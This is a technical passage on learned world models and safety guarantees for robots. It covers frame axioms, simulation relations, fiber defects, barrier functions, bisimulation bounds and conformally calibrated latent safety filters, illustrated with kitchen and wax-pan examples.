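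Prompts for later predictions include these rules under the heading "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules", with an instruction not to predict any change they exclude. The rules are the logicians' frame axioms written in plain English. They partly avoid the M × N problem, because the list contains only non-effects that the model has got wrong at least once.

Each rule has an evidence score that starts at 1. With n rules in memory, an observation that supports the rule adds 1/n and one that contradicts it subtracts 1/n. The prompt includes only rules with a score above zero, so a false rule takes more contradictions to remove when memory holds more rules. It drops out of the prompt after 20 more contradictions than confirmations if there are 20 rules in memory, and after 100 more if there are 100.

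WorldEvolver has a second memory, which stores past transitions and retrieves the five whose actions most resemble the current one. Zhang and colleagues tested each memory alone and both together on two text environments, the household game ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments. The figures are the percentage of predicted observations that matched the real text exactly:

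| | No memory | Rules only | Past transitions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 3.6 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 2.7 | 6.7 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 0.4 | 2.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 7.6 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

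Most of the improvement comes from past transitions. Rules alone add between 0.3 and 5.8 percentage points, and adding rules to past transitions gains between 0.1 and 16.9. The largest gain stayed between 13 and 21 points when Zhang and colleagues varied how many mismatches the model reads before it writes rules, but it is the only gain from rules above six points.

Exact matching also measures persistence imprecisely. A model that has every fact right still fails if it doesn't know how the game phrases things, which probably explains much of the very poor results in the first column and much of the benefit of seeing examples. The figures don't separate missed changes from invented ones, so they can't show that the rules work by preventing invented ones. The rules don't help with missed changes, because the prompt asks only for facts that should have stayed the same.

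One reported failure is a plain case of persistence. The agent tried to take a bottle of soap from a bin, and the game returned a message that nothing happened. The model had retrieved earlier examples of successful pickups and predicted another success.

Better predictions did not reliably lead to better decisions. In the planning tests, results with GPT-5.4-mini were mixed, and the confidence intervals with and without WorldEvolver overlapped. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, reran WorldEvolver with three language models. In four of six settings, it completed fewer tasks than ReAct, a standard agent with no separate world model. They also reused WorldEvolver's two memories in a system that compares several possible actions before each step. That system beat ReAct in five of the six settings when agents had five attempts.

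The name "frame axiom" overstates what WorldEvolver's rules can guarantee in a certificate. In the situation calculus, a frame axiom holds in every situation of the model because somebody has stipulated it, and every proof must be consistent with it. WorldEvolver's rules summarise a limited run of experience, so "Opening a cupboard does not move what is inside it" could pass hundreds of checks and fail the first time a cup is leaning against the door. The language model may still predict a change that a rule forbids, because the rule is only text in a prompt. However, an auditor can read the list of rules and strike out a bad entry.

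### Keeping a world running

Most of these tests score one prediction at a time. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "simulator" only for models whose chained predictions still obey the laws of their domain. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a similar requirement, in two separate tracks.

In the deduction track, a program called the engine runs a small world by fixed rules, such as a leaking space station or a town on the eve of an outbreak. The language model predicts which recorded properties will change and what their new values will be. The score is

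F1 = 2H / (P + R)

where P is the number of changes the model predicted, R is the number that really occurred, and H is the number it got exactly right. If five properties change and the model predicts four changes, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. Missed and invented changes both lower the score, and a model that always predicts "no change" gets zero. Copying therefore earns nothing here, unlike in the text games.

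When the models had detailed rules but no feedback, their average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.72. With only a qualitative description of the rules, none scored above 0.15. The models could often still predict which processes would occur, but not the resulting values. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the descriptions left out numbers that nobody could have worked out without feedback.

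Scores also fell as the predictions reached further ahead, from 0.68 to 0.44 with detailed rules and from 0.27 to 0.04 without them. In another version, the model controlled one character and saw the true state after each action. Scores then fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, even without detailed rules. But when the models had to look 48 time units ahead from the current state, the best model averaged 0.225. Feedback kept the models up to date on the current state but did not make them good at the long rollouts that a certificate depends on.

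In the maintenance track, the roles are reversed. The language model reads a story in instalments and has to keep a record of the story's world correct by calling operations on that record. Suppose a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to get in. The model has to record the arrival, then the handover, even if the story doesn't mention it, and then the opening of the gate. Chen and colleagues scored completion, mainly the share of required events that the model carried out, and relations, the share of requirements on cause, order and timing that it met. Another language model judged whether each event had taken place, and programs checked the relations.

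On the nine stories that all eight models worked through, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 for completion and from 0.51 to 0.74 for relations. Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest on both. Scores fell from one instalment to the next, and relations scores also fell as the models had to build more of the world themselves. The average pass rate for causal requirements dropped from 0.68, when the models received all the necessary types of object and operation, to 0.36, when they received only a map. Causal requirements are harder to meet partly because one missing event fails every requirement that involves it. Four of the eight models were "Flash" versions, built to be fast and cheap, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

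An average can also hide a collapse. On one long story at medium difficulty, GLM 5.3 Flash collapsed early, never recovered, and finished with a completion score of 0.04. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had no such collapse in 93 runs.

### What an external record fixes

In the maintenance track, the engine stores the state of the world outside the language model, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it. The engine changes the state only when the model submits a valid operation, and each operation writes to at most one property. If nothing writes to the burner's entry, it is still "lit" after a thousand steps, exactly as it would be in a STRIPS list. The engine also keeps a log of every change that an auditor can replay.

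However, the record is only as accurate as the operations. The engine checks that an operation has the right format and refers to things that exist, but not that it makes sense, so it stores invented changes as well as real ones. It also keeps any mistake until something corrects it. For example, if the language model doesn't record that the robot lit the burner, the entry stays "off".

This record doesn't update itself either. The engine heats the water or boils the kettle dry only if the language model submits the operation, and GPT-4 was weakest at this kind of change in the text games. If the model omits the operation, the scene stays frozen, much as scenes did in the generated videos.

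At the hardest level, the language model also has to decide what the record contains. It starts with only the map and has to create the object types, the objects and the operations. If it never creates an entry for the burner, the engine can't preserve the burner's state.

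## When a proof about latent states holds for the real system

If a record has no entry for the burner, a proof about the record can be valid without showing whether the burner is lit. Likewise, a proof about latent states doesn't show anything about real states until someone establishes how the two are related. Computer scientists and control engineers have worked out several relations strong enough to make such a proof hold for the real system. They differ in what they require of the model and what they guarantee about the kitchen.

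Let x now be the complete state of the real kitchen, including anything no camera can see. E is the entire mapping from x, through the camera, to the latent state z = E(x).

### Allowing everything that can happen

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for an overapproximation where one is feasible. It has to meet two conditions:

- If the real system can go from x to x′ under an action, the model allows a step from E(x) to E(x′) under that action.
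- If x is unsafe, the model labels E(x) unsafe.

Suppose the robot chooses its actions from the latent state alone, and a verifier shows that no sequence of states the model allows, from any possible starting point, reaches a state labelled unsafe. For any real sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the model allows every step from E(xₜ) to E(xₜ₊₁), so E(x₀), E(x₁), E(x₂), … is a sequence the model allows. If some real state xₜ were unsafe, E(xₜ) would be a reachable state labelled unsafe, which the verifier has ruled out. Safety in the model therefore implies safety in the real system. Computer scientists call this step-by-step matching a simulation relation.

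The argument needs every real transition, as a model with three states shows:

- Lit: the burner is lit and the robot is in the kitchen.
- Off: the burner is off, wherever the robot is.
- Unattended: the burner is lit and the robot is out of the kitchen. This state is unsafe.

The robot starts in Lit and turns the burner off. In Off, it carries the tea to the living room. The model allows steps from Lit to Off and from Off to Off, so Unattended is unreachable and the proof succeeds. But in the real home, somebody may light the burner to fry an egg while the robot is away. The model lacks this step from Off to Unattended because it makes a mistake about persistence, assuming that an unlit burner stays unlit. The proof is still correct about the model, but the real home can reach the unsafe state, with the burner lit and the robot out of the kitchen, in two steps. If an engineer adds the missing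 step to the model, the verifier finds this route.

Superfluous transitions don't make a model unsound. If the model wrongly allowed a step from Lit to Unattended, the verifier would reject a safe plan, but it would never accept an unsafe one. A model can therefore be wrong about thousands of transitions and still be sound, as long as it omits no real ones. If it does omit any, it can be useless for a proof even when it is right about 99.99% of transitions.

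A neural network that returns a single next latent state is hardly ever an overapproximation, because its prediction is always slightly off. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two fixes for models known to be within ε of the real system. Engineers can tighten the specification to leave room for the error, or add the error to the model so that it allows every state within ε of the prediction. If the proof fails, they build a finer model with a smaller ε and try again.

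Finer models quickly become too large to search. A latent state of 20 numbers, each divided into ten intervals, has 10²⁰ cells. Abate contrasts this approach with one that needs no finite model, in which the verifier looks for a function of the state whose behaviour over any single step is enough to prove the property for all time.

### States on the same fiber

The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all real states that the encoder maps to it:

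E⁻¹(z) = {x : E(x) = z}

If nothing in the camera's image of a pan depends on how hot the pan is, then states that differ only in the pan's temperature lie on one fiber.

No function of the latent state can distinguish two states on the same fiber. Let r be any function of the latent state and the action. If E(x) = E(x′), then r(E(x), a) = r(E(x′), a) for every action a, because r receives the same inputs both times. If an action is safe in x but not in x′, r gives the wrong answer for one of them. Mootz and colleagues, whose maze model lost track of a block, point out that this applies to safety scores, barrier functions and monitors of the model's error. A larger or better-trained classifier doesn't help if its input is the same latent state.

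States can share a fiber for two reasons. If their camera images are identical, any encoder gives them the same latent state. If the images differ but the encoder drops the difference, another encoder could recover it. When an encoder also uses past images, x has to include that history, so two kitchens that look the same now can lie on different fibers because they looked different a minute ago.

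A proof may therefore count a latent state as safe only if its fiber contains no unsafe real state. This is the labelling condition for an overapproximation in another form. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the set of latent states that meet this condition as the induced latent safe set. It is what remains of the latent space after encoding every unsafe real state and removing the resulting latent states. The condition is strict because one unsafe state excludes its whole fiber, including any safe states on it. If every fiber contains an unsafe state, the set is empty and a proof cannot count any latent state as safe.

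### Barrier functions and the error of the dynamics

Lutkus and colleagues wanted to use latent states for proofs because the usual methods become intractable when a system has many variables. Their main tool for safety is the barrier function, a function φ that is zero or more only on states the proof counts as safe. In its step-by-step form, it has to satisfy

φ(f(z, a)) ≥ (1 − α) × φ(z)

where a is the action the controller chooses in z and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. With α = 0.05, one step may use up at most 5% of the remaining margin. A margin of 12 can shrink to 11.4 and then to 10.83, but it can't become negative. Checking the inequality for single steps is therefore enough for a proof about runs of any length.

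The inequality concerns the model's prediction f(z, a), whereas the robot ends up in a real state x′ with latent state E(x′). Let ε be the largest distance between the two, over all the real states in some region. Let K be the most that φ can change per unit of distance. Then each real step obeys

φ(E(x′)) ≥ (1 − α) × φ(E(x)) − Kε

The margin can now become negative, but only down to a fixed level. If φ is at −Kε/α before a step, then after it φ is at least

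(1 − α) × (−Kε/α) − Kε = −Kε/α

and if φ starts higher, it also stays above this level. Lutkus and colleagues therefore require that every latent state with φ of at least −Kε/α lie in the induced latent safe set. If φ measures degrees below a temperature limit, the error can shift it by 0.1 degrees per step and α is 0.05, the controller has to keep 0.1/0.05 = 2 degrees in reserve.

This reserve doesn't grow with time, because the robot takes a new image at every step and the inequality restarts from the encoder's real output. But ε is a worst case over a whole region, so an engineer can't get it from the average error on test data. The theorem also takes the induced latent safe set as given, and finding that set requires knowing where the encoder maps each unsafe state.

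Lutkus and colleagues also study stability, meaning that a system settles at a target. They show that a latent state can settle at its target while the real state does not, because an encoder that compresses always leaves some directions in which the real state can move without changing the latent state. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, have since trained barrier functions for robots that act directly from images.

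### The fiber defect

Removing every fiber that contains an unsafe state doesn't tell an engineer how far a given encoder is from being usable. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, replaced this all-or-nothing test with a number. Let h(x) measure the true safety of a real state, with h(x) ≥ 0 for safe states. On each fiber, choose one reference state x_z that can really occur. The fiber defect is

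D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x), over all states x on the fiber that can really occur

It measures how much less safe the real state could be than the reference state without any change in z. It doesn't penalize the encoder for safer states or for states that the robot can never bring about.

Suppose that a pan must not get hotter than 72 degrees, so that h(x) is 72 minus its temperature. The encoder maps a pan at 60 degrees and a pan at 75 degrees to the same latent state. Take the cooler pan as the reference:

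- The reference state's margin is 72 − 60 = 12.
- The hotter pan's margin is 72 − 75 = −3.
- The defect is 12 − (−3) = 15.

The latent state guarantees only a margin of at least 12 − 15 = −3, so it certifies nothing. Choosing the hotter pan as the reference doesn't help, because the defect is then 0 but the reference margin is −3. Mootz and colleagues show that these changes in the defect and the reference margin always cancel, provided φ equals the reference state's true margin.

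Their main theorem combines the defect with the error of the dynamics. If φ(z) is never higher than the reference state's true margin, then at every moment

h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

Suppose a better encoder limits the defect to 10 degrees on every fiber, and the dynamics require the 2-degree margin calculated above. The controller then has to keep φ at 12 or more in the model so that φ stays at 10 or more in reality and the pan stays within its limit. If φ is the reference state's exact margin, the robot can plan only for reference temperatures up to 60 degrees, although the pan can withstand 72. The verifier also has to prove the barrier inequality again at this stricter limit, and the proof may fail.

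A perfect latent model doesn't make the defect small. In an example from Mootz and colleagues, the latent state stays at 0.5 and the model predicts this exactly. A hidden quantity v, which starts no higher than 0.8, meanwhile changes at the rate 0.5 − c × v, and the true margin is 0.5 − 0.5v. The latent barrier reads 0.5 throughout. What happens to the real system depends on c, the strength with which v returns towards zero:

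| c | Highest value of v | Lowest true margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| 0.25 | approaches 2 | approaches −0.5 |
| 0 or less | no limit | no limit |

No certificate can exist in the last row, because it would have to assign the latent state a number no higher than the true margin of every state on its fiber, and there is no such number. A monitor that compares predictions with new observations doesn't help either, because the prediction error is zero on both safe and unsafe runs. Mootz and colleagues prove that no monitor helps if it sees only the history of latent states and actions.

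For linear systems, a theorem comes close to a complete answer. Under some further conditions, a certificate carries over to the real system with a finite reserve if and only if safety doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows on its own. The theorem leaves out persistent facts, which neither grow nor shrink on their own. For these, whether the defect is finite depends on what can happen to them. The setting of a hidden burner stays within the range of its knob, so the defect is finite. The amount of gas that has leaked into a sealed room also persists, but it keeps adding up. Even a finite defect can make certification impossible. If a lit and an unlit burner share a latent state, no certificate based on that state can show that the burner is off, however reliably the burner stays as it is.

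Mootz and colleagues also tested which of the two reserves reveals a bad encoder. They trained 60 small encoders for a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track of limited length. Half were trained with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. All but one of the 60 kept the cart on the track. The dynamics error didn't identify the plain encoders as worse, and its average was slightly lower for them (0.96 against 1.29). The estimated defect separated the two groups completely, with a median of 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for the others, on a scale where the centre of the track has a margin of 1. The estimated bound left a usable stretch of track for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss and for none of the plain ones. These are estimates from samples, so they can show that an encoder is poor but can't certify that it is good. The encoders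 also received the true physical state as input, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

### Errors that build up in a rollout

No new images arrive when a verifier analyses a whole plan in advance, so it has to bound the error of the entire rollout.

Let eₜ be the distance after t steps between the real latent state zₜ = E(xₜ) and the rollout's prediction ẑₜ. Two things contribute to the next error. The model makes a new error of at most ε even when it starts from the correct latent state. It also starts from a slightly wrong one, and a step can magnify an existing difference by a factor of at most L. So

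eₜ₊₁ ≤ ε + L × eₜ

Starting from e₀ = 0, the bound is ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After T steps it is

e_T ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε × (L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

for any L other than 1. With ε = 0.01, L = 1.1 and T = 20, L^T is about 6.73 and the bound is about 0.57. If the latent state distinguishes a lit from an unlit burner by a distance of 1, a verifier that assigns each prediction to the nearer of the two can no longer tell them apart, because 0.57 is more than half of that distance. By step 100, the bound is about 1,378.

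If L is 1, errors add up without being amplified, and the bound is εT, or 0.2 after 20 steps. The earlier calculation for a drifting burner coordinate had L = 1. If L is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, however long the rollout, which is why the self-correcting burner coordinate allowed proofs over many steps. The stability proof of Lutkus and colleagues uses the same sum with a factor below 1.

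Training a model to have L below 1 everywhere would be a mistake, though, because it would shrink every difference between two latent states, including differences the model needs to preserve. With L = 0.9, latent states for a lit and an unlit burner that start 1 apart are at most about 0.005 apart after 50 identical actions. A model that preserves this difference therefore needs one region around "lit" and another around "unlit", each pulling nearby states inwards, with a boundary between them where small differences grow. The verifier has to prove that the rollout starts in the right region and stays there.

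### Bisimulation and bounds estimated from experience

A simulation relation requires the model to match reality but not the reverse. Bisimulation requires both. In a system with chance, two states are bisimilar if they have the same safety labels and, for every action, the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. Two kitchens that differ only in the colour of a cup are bisimilar if colour affects neither the safety labels nor what happens next. A full kettle and a nearly empty one are not bisimilar, even if both are safe now, because the nearly empty one will boil dry sooner.

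If an encoder merges only bisimilar states and the latent model has the right probabilities, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is the same in the model as in reality. No learned encoder achieves this exactly, so *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) measures how far a model is from this ideal. The method starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a neural network has already learned. It uses runs of this policy to train an encoder that maps each state to a string of bits, a latent model with transition probabilities between these strings, and a simplified policy that sees only the latent state.

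Their measure is the transition loss, written ℓ here. For a real state x and an action a, compare two distributions over the next latent state z′: the real one, P(z′ | x, a), and the model's, Q(z′ | E(x), a). Their distance is

½ × the sum over all z′ of |P(z′ | x, a) − Q(z′ | E(x), a)|

If a burner actually goes out with probability 10% and the model gives probability 1 to it staying lit, the distance is 0.1. The loss ℓ is the average distance over the states and actions that occur under the simplified policy. It is called a local loss because it leaves out all other states and actions.

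Let V(x) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from x, discounted so that an event t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much, and let W(z) be the same quantity in the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

the average of |V(x) − W(E(x))| over the states the policy visits ≤ γℓ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the model's effective horizon is roughly 100 steps and the right-hand side is 99ℓ, so a loss of 0.001 allows an average error of about ten percentage points.

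The method doesn't require knowing the real probabilities. The robot runs the simplified policy, and at each step we look up the probability that the model gave to the latent state that followed. The estimate of the loss is one minus the average of these probabilities. The method's formula treats the steps as draws from the policy's long-run behaviour, and it gives about 30,000 steps for an accuracy of 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many states the environment has. When events are truly random, the estimate errs on the side of caution by overstating the loss. If a coin toss decides what happens next, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 although the loss is zero.

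Measured losses have been far too high for this bound to be useful. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training and reported upper limits on the transition loss of 0.13 to 0.65 for five standard control tasks, with γ = 0.99. The bound multiplies these by 99, so it allows errors of 13 to 64 in a quantity that can't exceed 1. Inside the latent models, the discounted probability of failure was at most 7%, and the simplified policies worked about as well as the originals when the researchers ran them. But the bound doesn't connect the 7% to the real tasks. Better training may not be enough to close the gap. If states on one fiber go on to different latent states, even the best possible model has a substantial loss, because z alone doesn't determine what comes next.

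An average also protects rare states badly. If the model is completely wrong about one visited state in 10,000, this adds only 0.0001 to the loss, and that state may be the one with the gas leak. For two particular states x₁ and x₂ on the same fiber, Delgrange and colleagues prove that their values differ by at most

γℓ/(1 − γ) × (1/p₁ + 1/p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of time that the policy spends in each. With a loss of 0.0001 and two states that the policy visits once in 1,000 steps, this comes to almost 20, so it excludes nothing.

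In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) derive an error bound for the start of a task, which is closer to what a user wants to know. The bound is the loss multiplied by the average episode length and by 1/(1 − γ). For episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the loss would have to be below 0.00001 for the bound to guarantee an error below ten percentage points. In tests on a simulated grid with moving obstacles, their controllers came much closer to the model's predictions than such a bound requires, but the tests do not guarantee this accuracy.

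All these results assume that the encoder preserves the safety labels. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving some bits of the latent state for the labels and copying them in from outside. The method therefore relies on an outside source to determine at every step whether the burner is lit. Given that information, the bound covers how well the model predicts what happens next.

### A new policy or a new kitchen

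A bound estimated from samples applies only to the policy that produced them. In the 2023 work, it covers the simplified policy but not the original one, even though the two behave alike. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses two small examples to show what can go wrong when a robot uses its model to find a better policy.

In one case, the old policy almost never enters a certain region, so the model's errors there have almost no effect on the loss. The model predicts a reward of 20 in that region, where the real rewards are negative, so the best policy according to the model goes straight there.

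In the other example, the encoder merges two states into one latent state. This is harmless under the old policy, which does the same thing in both states with nearly the same results. Then the robot discovers an action that earns 2 points in the more common state, and starts taking it whenever it sees the shared latent state. In the rarer state, the action loses 20 points. If the robot reaches that state one time in ten, the average result is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. Similarly, an encoder could merge full and empty kettles without consequence until the robot learned to light the burner.

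Delgrange and colleagues prove that the bound carries over if the new policy stays close enough to the old one, meaning that no action becomes more than 1/γ times as probable as before in any state. This limit is needed because such ratios multiply from step to step, and the discount has to shrink faster than they grow. With γ = 0.99, an action that the old policy chose half the time may be chosen at most 50.5% of the time. Larger changes have to be made in small stages, with new data and a new estimate at each.

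Overapproximation holds up better when the policy changes. It covers everything that can happen under any action, however rarely a policy chooses it, so a verifier can check a new policy against the same model. Barrier functions lie in between. The limit ε applies to the region and controller for which it was established, and a new controller can reach states that the old one never did. If one of these states is an overheated pan that the encoder maps to a familiar latent state, the fiber defect rises even though the encoder hasn't changed.

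A new environment can break any of these guarantees. If the new kitchen has a burner that relights itself, the old model is missing that transition, and the proof fails as it did in the three-state example. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that safety checks on latent states can rate risky situations as safe with high confidence when the training data didn't cover them.

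*Safety Certificate Against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* explains that hidden variables can shift the statistics a system observes while the underlying mechanism stays the same, and that this is enough to invalidate certificates learned from data. Suppose that in every training kitchen, steam rose from the pots on lit burners, and the encoder learned to detect steam instead of flames. In a home where people keep lids on their pots, the burners work exactly as before, but the encoder now maps lit and unlit ones to the same latent state. An engineer can estimate the transition loss again in the new home, but the robot must first take another 30,000 steps there, and no bound covers those steps.

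## What happens when the latent state omits a safety-relevant quantity

A latent safety filter is a program that checks a robot's proposed actions against a learned world model and overrides those it predicts will end in failure. It offers less than a certificate, but researchers have run such filters on real robots, and their results show how omitting a quantity affects a filter in practice. If the latent state leaves out the temperature of a pan, the filter may let the pan overheat, and it may also block safe actions.

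### How the filter decides

The design comes from Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025). It adds three learned parts to an encoder and its latent dynamics. A classifier gives each latent state a score m(z), positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. A value function V predicts the lowest score the robot will meet from now on if it does its best to stay safe. A backup policy chooses the actions that achieve this. The value function has to satisfy

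V(z) = min(m(z), the largest V(f(z, a)) over all actions a)

Suppose wax must not get hotter than 72 degrees, and it warms by one more degree after the robot takes it off the heat. At 71.5 degrees the classifier still rates the wax as safe, but V is already negative, because the wax will reach 72.5 degrees even if the robot lifts it immediately. The backup policy has to take over by 71 degrees.

V and the backup policy are trained on rollouts of the world model, not on trials with the robot. During operation, the robot's ordinary controller proposes an action a, and the filter computes V(f(z, a)). If the result is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

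Model-predictive shielding is a simpler variant without V. It rolls out the next few proposed actions, takes the highest failure probability over those steps, and switches to a fixed fallback, such as holding still, if that probability is too high. In both designs, every calculation starts from z, so neither can distinguish two real states that map to the same z.

### A pan of wax and a bottle of rice

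In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 degrees. The ordinary controller kept the pan on the plate, so the filter had to lift it in time. One filter used a world model that received only colour images. Another used a model that also received infrared images, which show temperature directly. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85%.

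The colour filter intervened earlier on average than the filter with infrared, but its backup policy usually left the pan where it was. Rollouts on held-out recordings suggest that this was because the colour model often predicted overheating that did not occur. It did so in 14.9% of the rollouts, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. The two models missed overheating about equally often (1.8% and 2.0%). In one example, the colour model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. If the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as waiting, the backup policy has no basis for choosing to lift.

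In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but in the colour images it looked burnt only after it had left. The colour-only policy learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where it overheated without ever appearing burnt.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. The world models had learned from 650 recorded motions, half of them with an empty bottle. Kim and colleagues then let the arm pour from a full bottle 50 times without intervening, and checked the spill probability each model had predicted for the actions that caused the spill. The colour-only model's prediction was below 0.2 in more than half of these cases. With a model that also received touch data from the gripper, the prediction was below 0.2 only once.

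### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the wax an estimation gap, meaning that the current observation isn't enough to determine whether the robot is violating the constraint. The problem with the rice is a prediction gap, because a spill is visible once it happens but can't be predicted from the images before it.

To detect estimation gaps, they estimate the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y:

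I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is again entropy, which measures uncertainty. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty about the label that the observation removes. For example, if a tenth of all moments are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits, and an observation with a share of 0.22 leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty. The true share is hard to compute, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and calculate a lower bound from its errors.

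For the wax, the share was 0.221 with colour images, 0.801 with infrared and 0.853 with both. The classifier's accuracy differed much less, at 87% with colour and 97% with infrared. When most moments are safe, a classifier can be right most of the time by always answering "safe".

For the rice, colour images scored 0.962 because they show spilled grains clearly. A good score on this measure therefore does not show whether the model has prediction gaps. Finding those requires rolling the model forward and comparing its predictions with what happened. Even then, an average can hide differences between models. Over all the rice rollouts, the colour model's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.988, against 0.991 with touch. The models differed on only a small fraction of the rollouts, and on those the model with touch was right about three times out of four.

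### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

Infrared cameras cost money, so Kim and colleagues used one only during training. They trained a world model to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from colour input. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The new model's latent state still carried little information about temperature, with a mutual-information score of 0.15, no better than before. The model had learned more about the effects of actions, including that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it. Without a reliable estimate of the wax's temperature, it intervened early and inconsistently, at about 67 degrees on average with a standard deviation of about 4, when infrared brightness is converted to degrees on a linear scale. The filter that had infrared at run time waited until about 71 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The paper's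 confidence interval for 20 successes in 20 trials includes true success rates as low as 80%.

### Conformal calibration

For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the world models alone and changed the threshold at which the shield steps in. They chose it by conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision rule with a known error rate. It works as follows for a target of δ = 0.12, meaning that the shield may accept at most 12% of the actions that would cause a spill:

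1. Record n = 50 spills, and note the failure probability that the model gave each of the actions responsible.
2. Sort these 50 numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = δ(n + 1) = 0.12 × 51 = 6.12 and round down to 6.
4. Use the sixth-lowest number as the threshold, and accept an action only if its failure probability is below it.

To prove this, suppose a new spill-causing action comes from the same source as the 50 recorded ones. Its failure probability is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The shield accepts the action only if that probability is among the lowest six. The chance of this is 6/51, or 11.8%.

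The threshold was 0.02 for the colour model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In new trials, both shields let the arm spill from a full bottle 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the model with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the colour model allowed 18%.

The bound holds however poor the score is. A shield that refused 88% of all pours at random would also satisfy it. The colour shield came close to this. It refused 86% of pours from full bottles and 82% from empty ones, so it met its safety target almost entirely by refusing to pour.

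### What the bound assumes

The ranking argument requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have arrived in is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this requirement, but successive moments of one robot run do not, because each depends on what came before. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate with whole trajectories, and Kim and colleagues take one action from each spill. Engineers also have to finalize the encoder and the scoring function before they look at the calibration data.

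Low error rates require many recorded failures. The count k must be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. To accept at most one hazard in a thousand, engineers need at least 999 recorded hazards. Long plans also require many calibration examples. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) calibrate both the classifier and a bound on the error of the latent dynamics, then plan so that the whole range of likely latent states stays within the safe region. To keep the chance that any dynamics error exceeds its bound below δ over T steps, they allow a chance of only δ/T per step. For 5% over 50 steps, that is 0.1% per step, which again requires at least 999 calibration examples. Their guarantee also assumes that the errors a robot meets while acting are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

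A filter can break the exchangeability assumption because it changes what the robot does. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, note that exchangeability can fail if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) reports a related effect, in which more cautious thresholds did not reliably improve safety. The paper suggests this is because it ran only 50 trials per setting and because switching to the backup policy earlier puts that policy in situations it never met in training.

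Cao and Bansal address this problem by monitoring the prediction error while the robot acts. Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder then produces, and it becomes more cautious as the difference grows. In a simulation, a car reached a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. The warning signal used by Seo and colleagues, disagreement among several learned predictors, stayed low until the car crashed. But monitoring prediction error cannot detect an omitted quantity that leaves the error at zero.

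### Why one omission can look like recklessness or caution

Suppose the colour model gives every pour a failure probability of 0.1, because its latent state doesn't distinguish full bottles from empty ones. With a threshold of 0.2, the shield accepts every pour, and every full bottle spills. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 makes the shield refuse every pour, including the harmless ones, and no other threshold would make it refuse only the full bottles.

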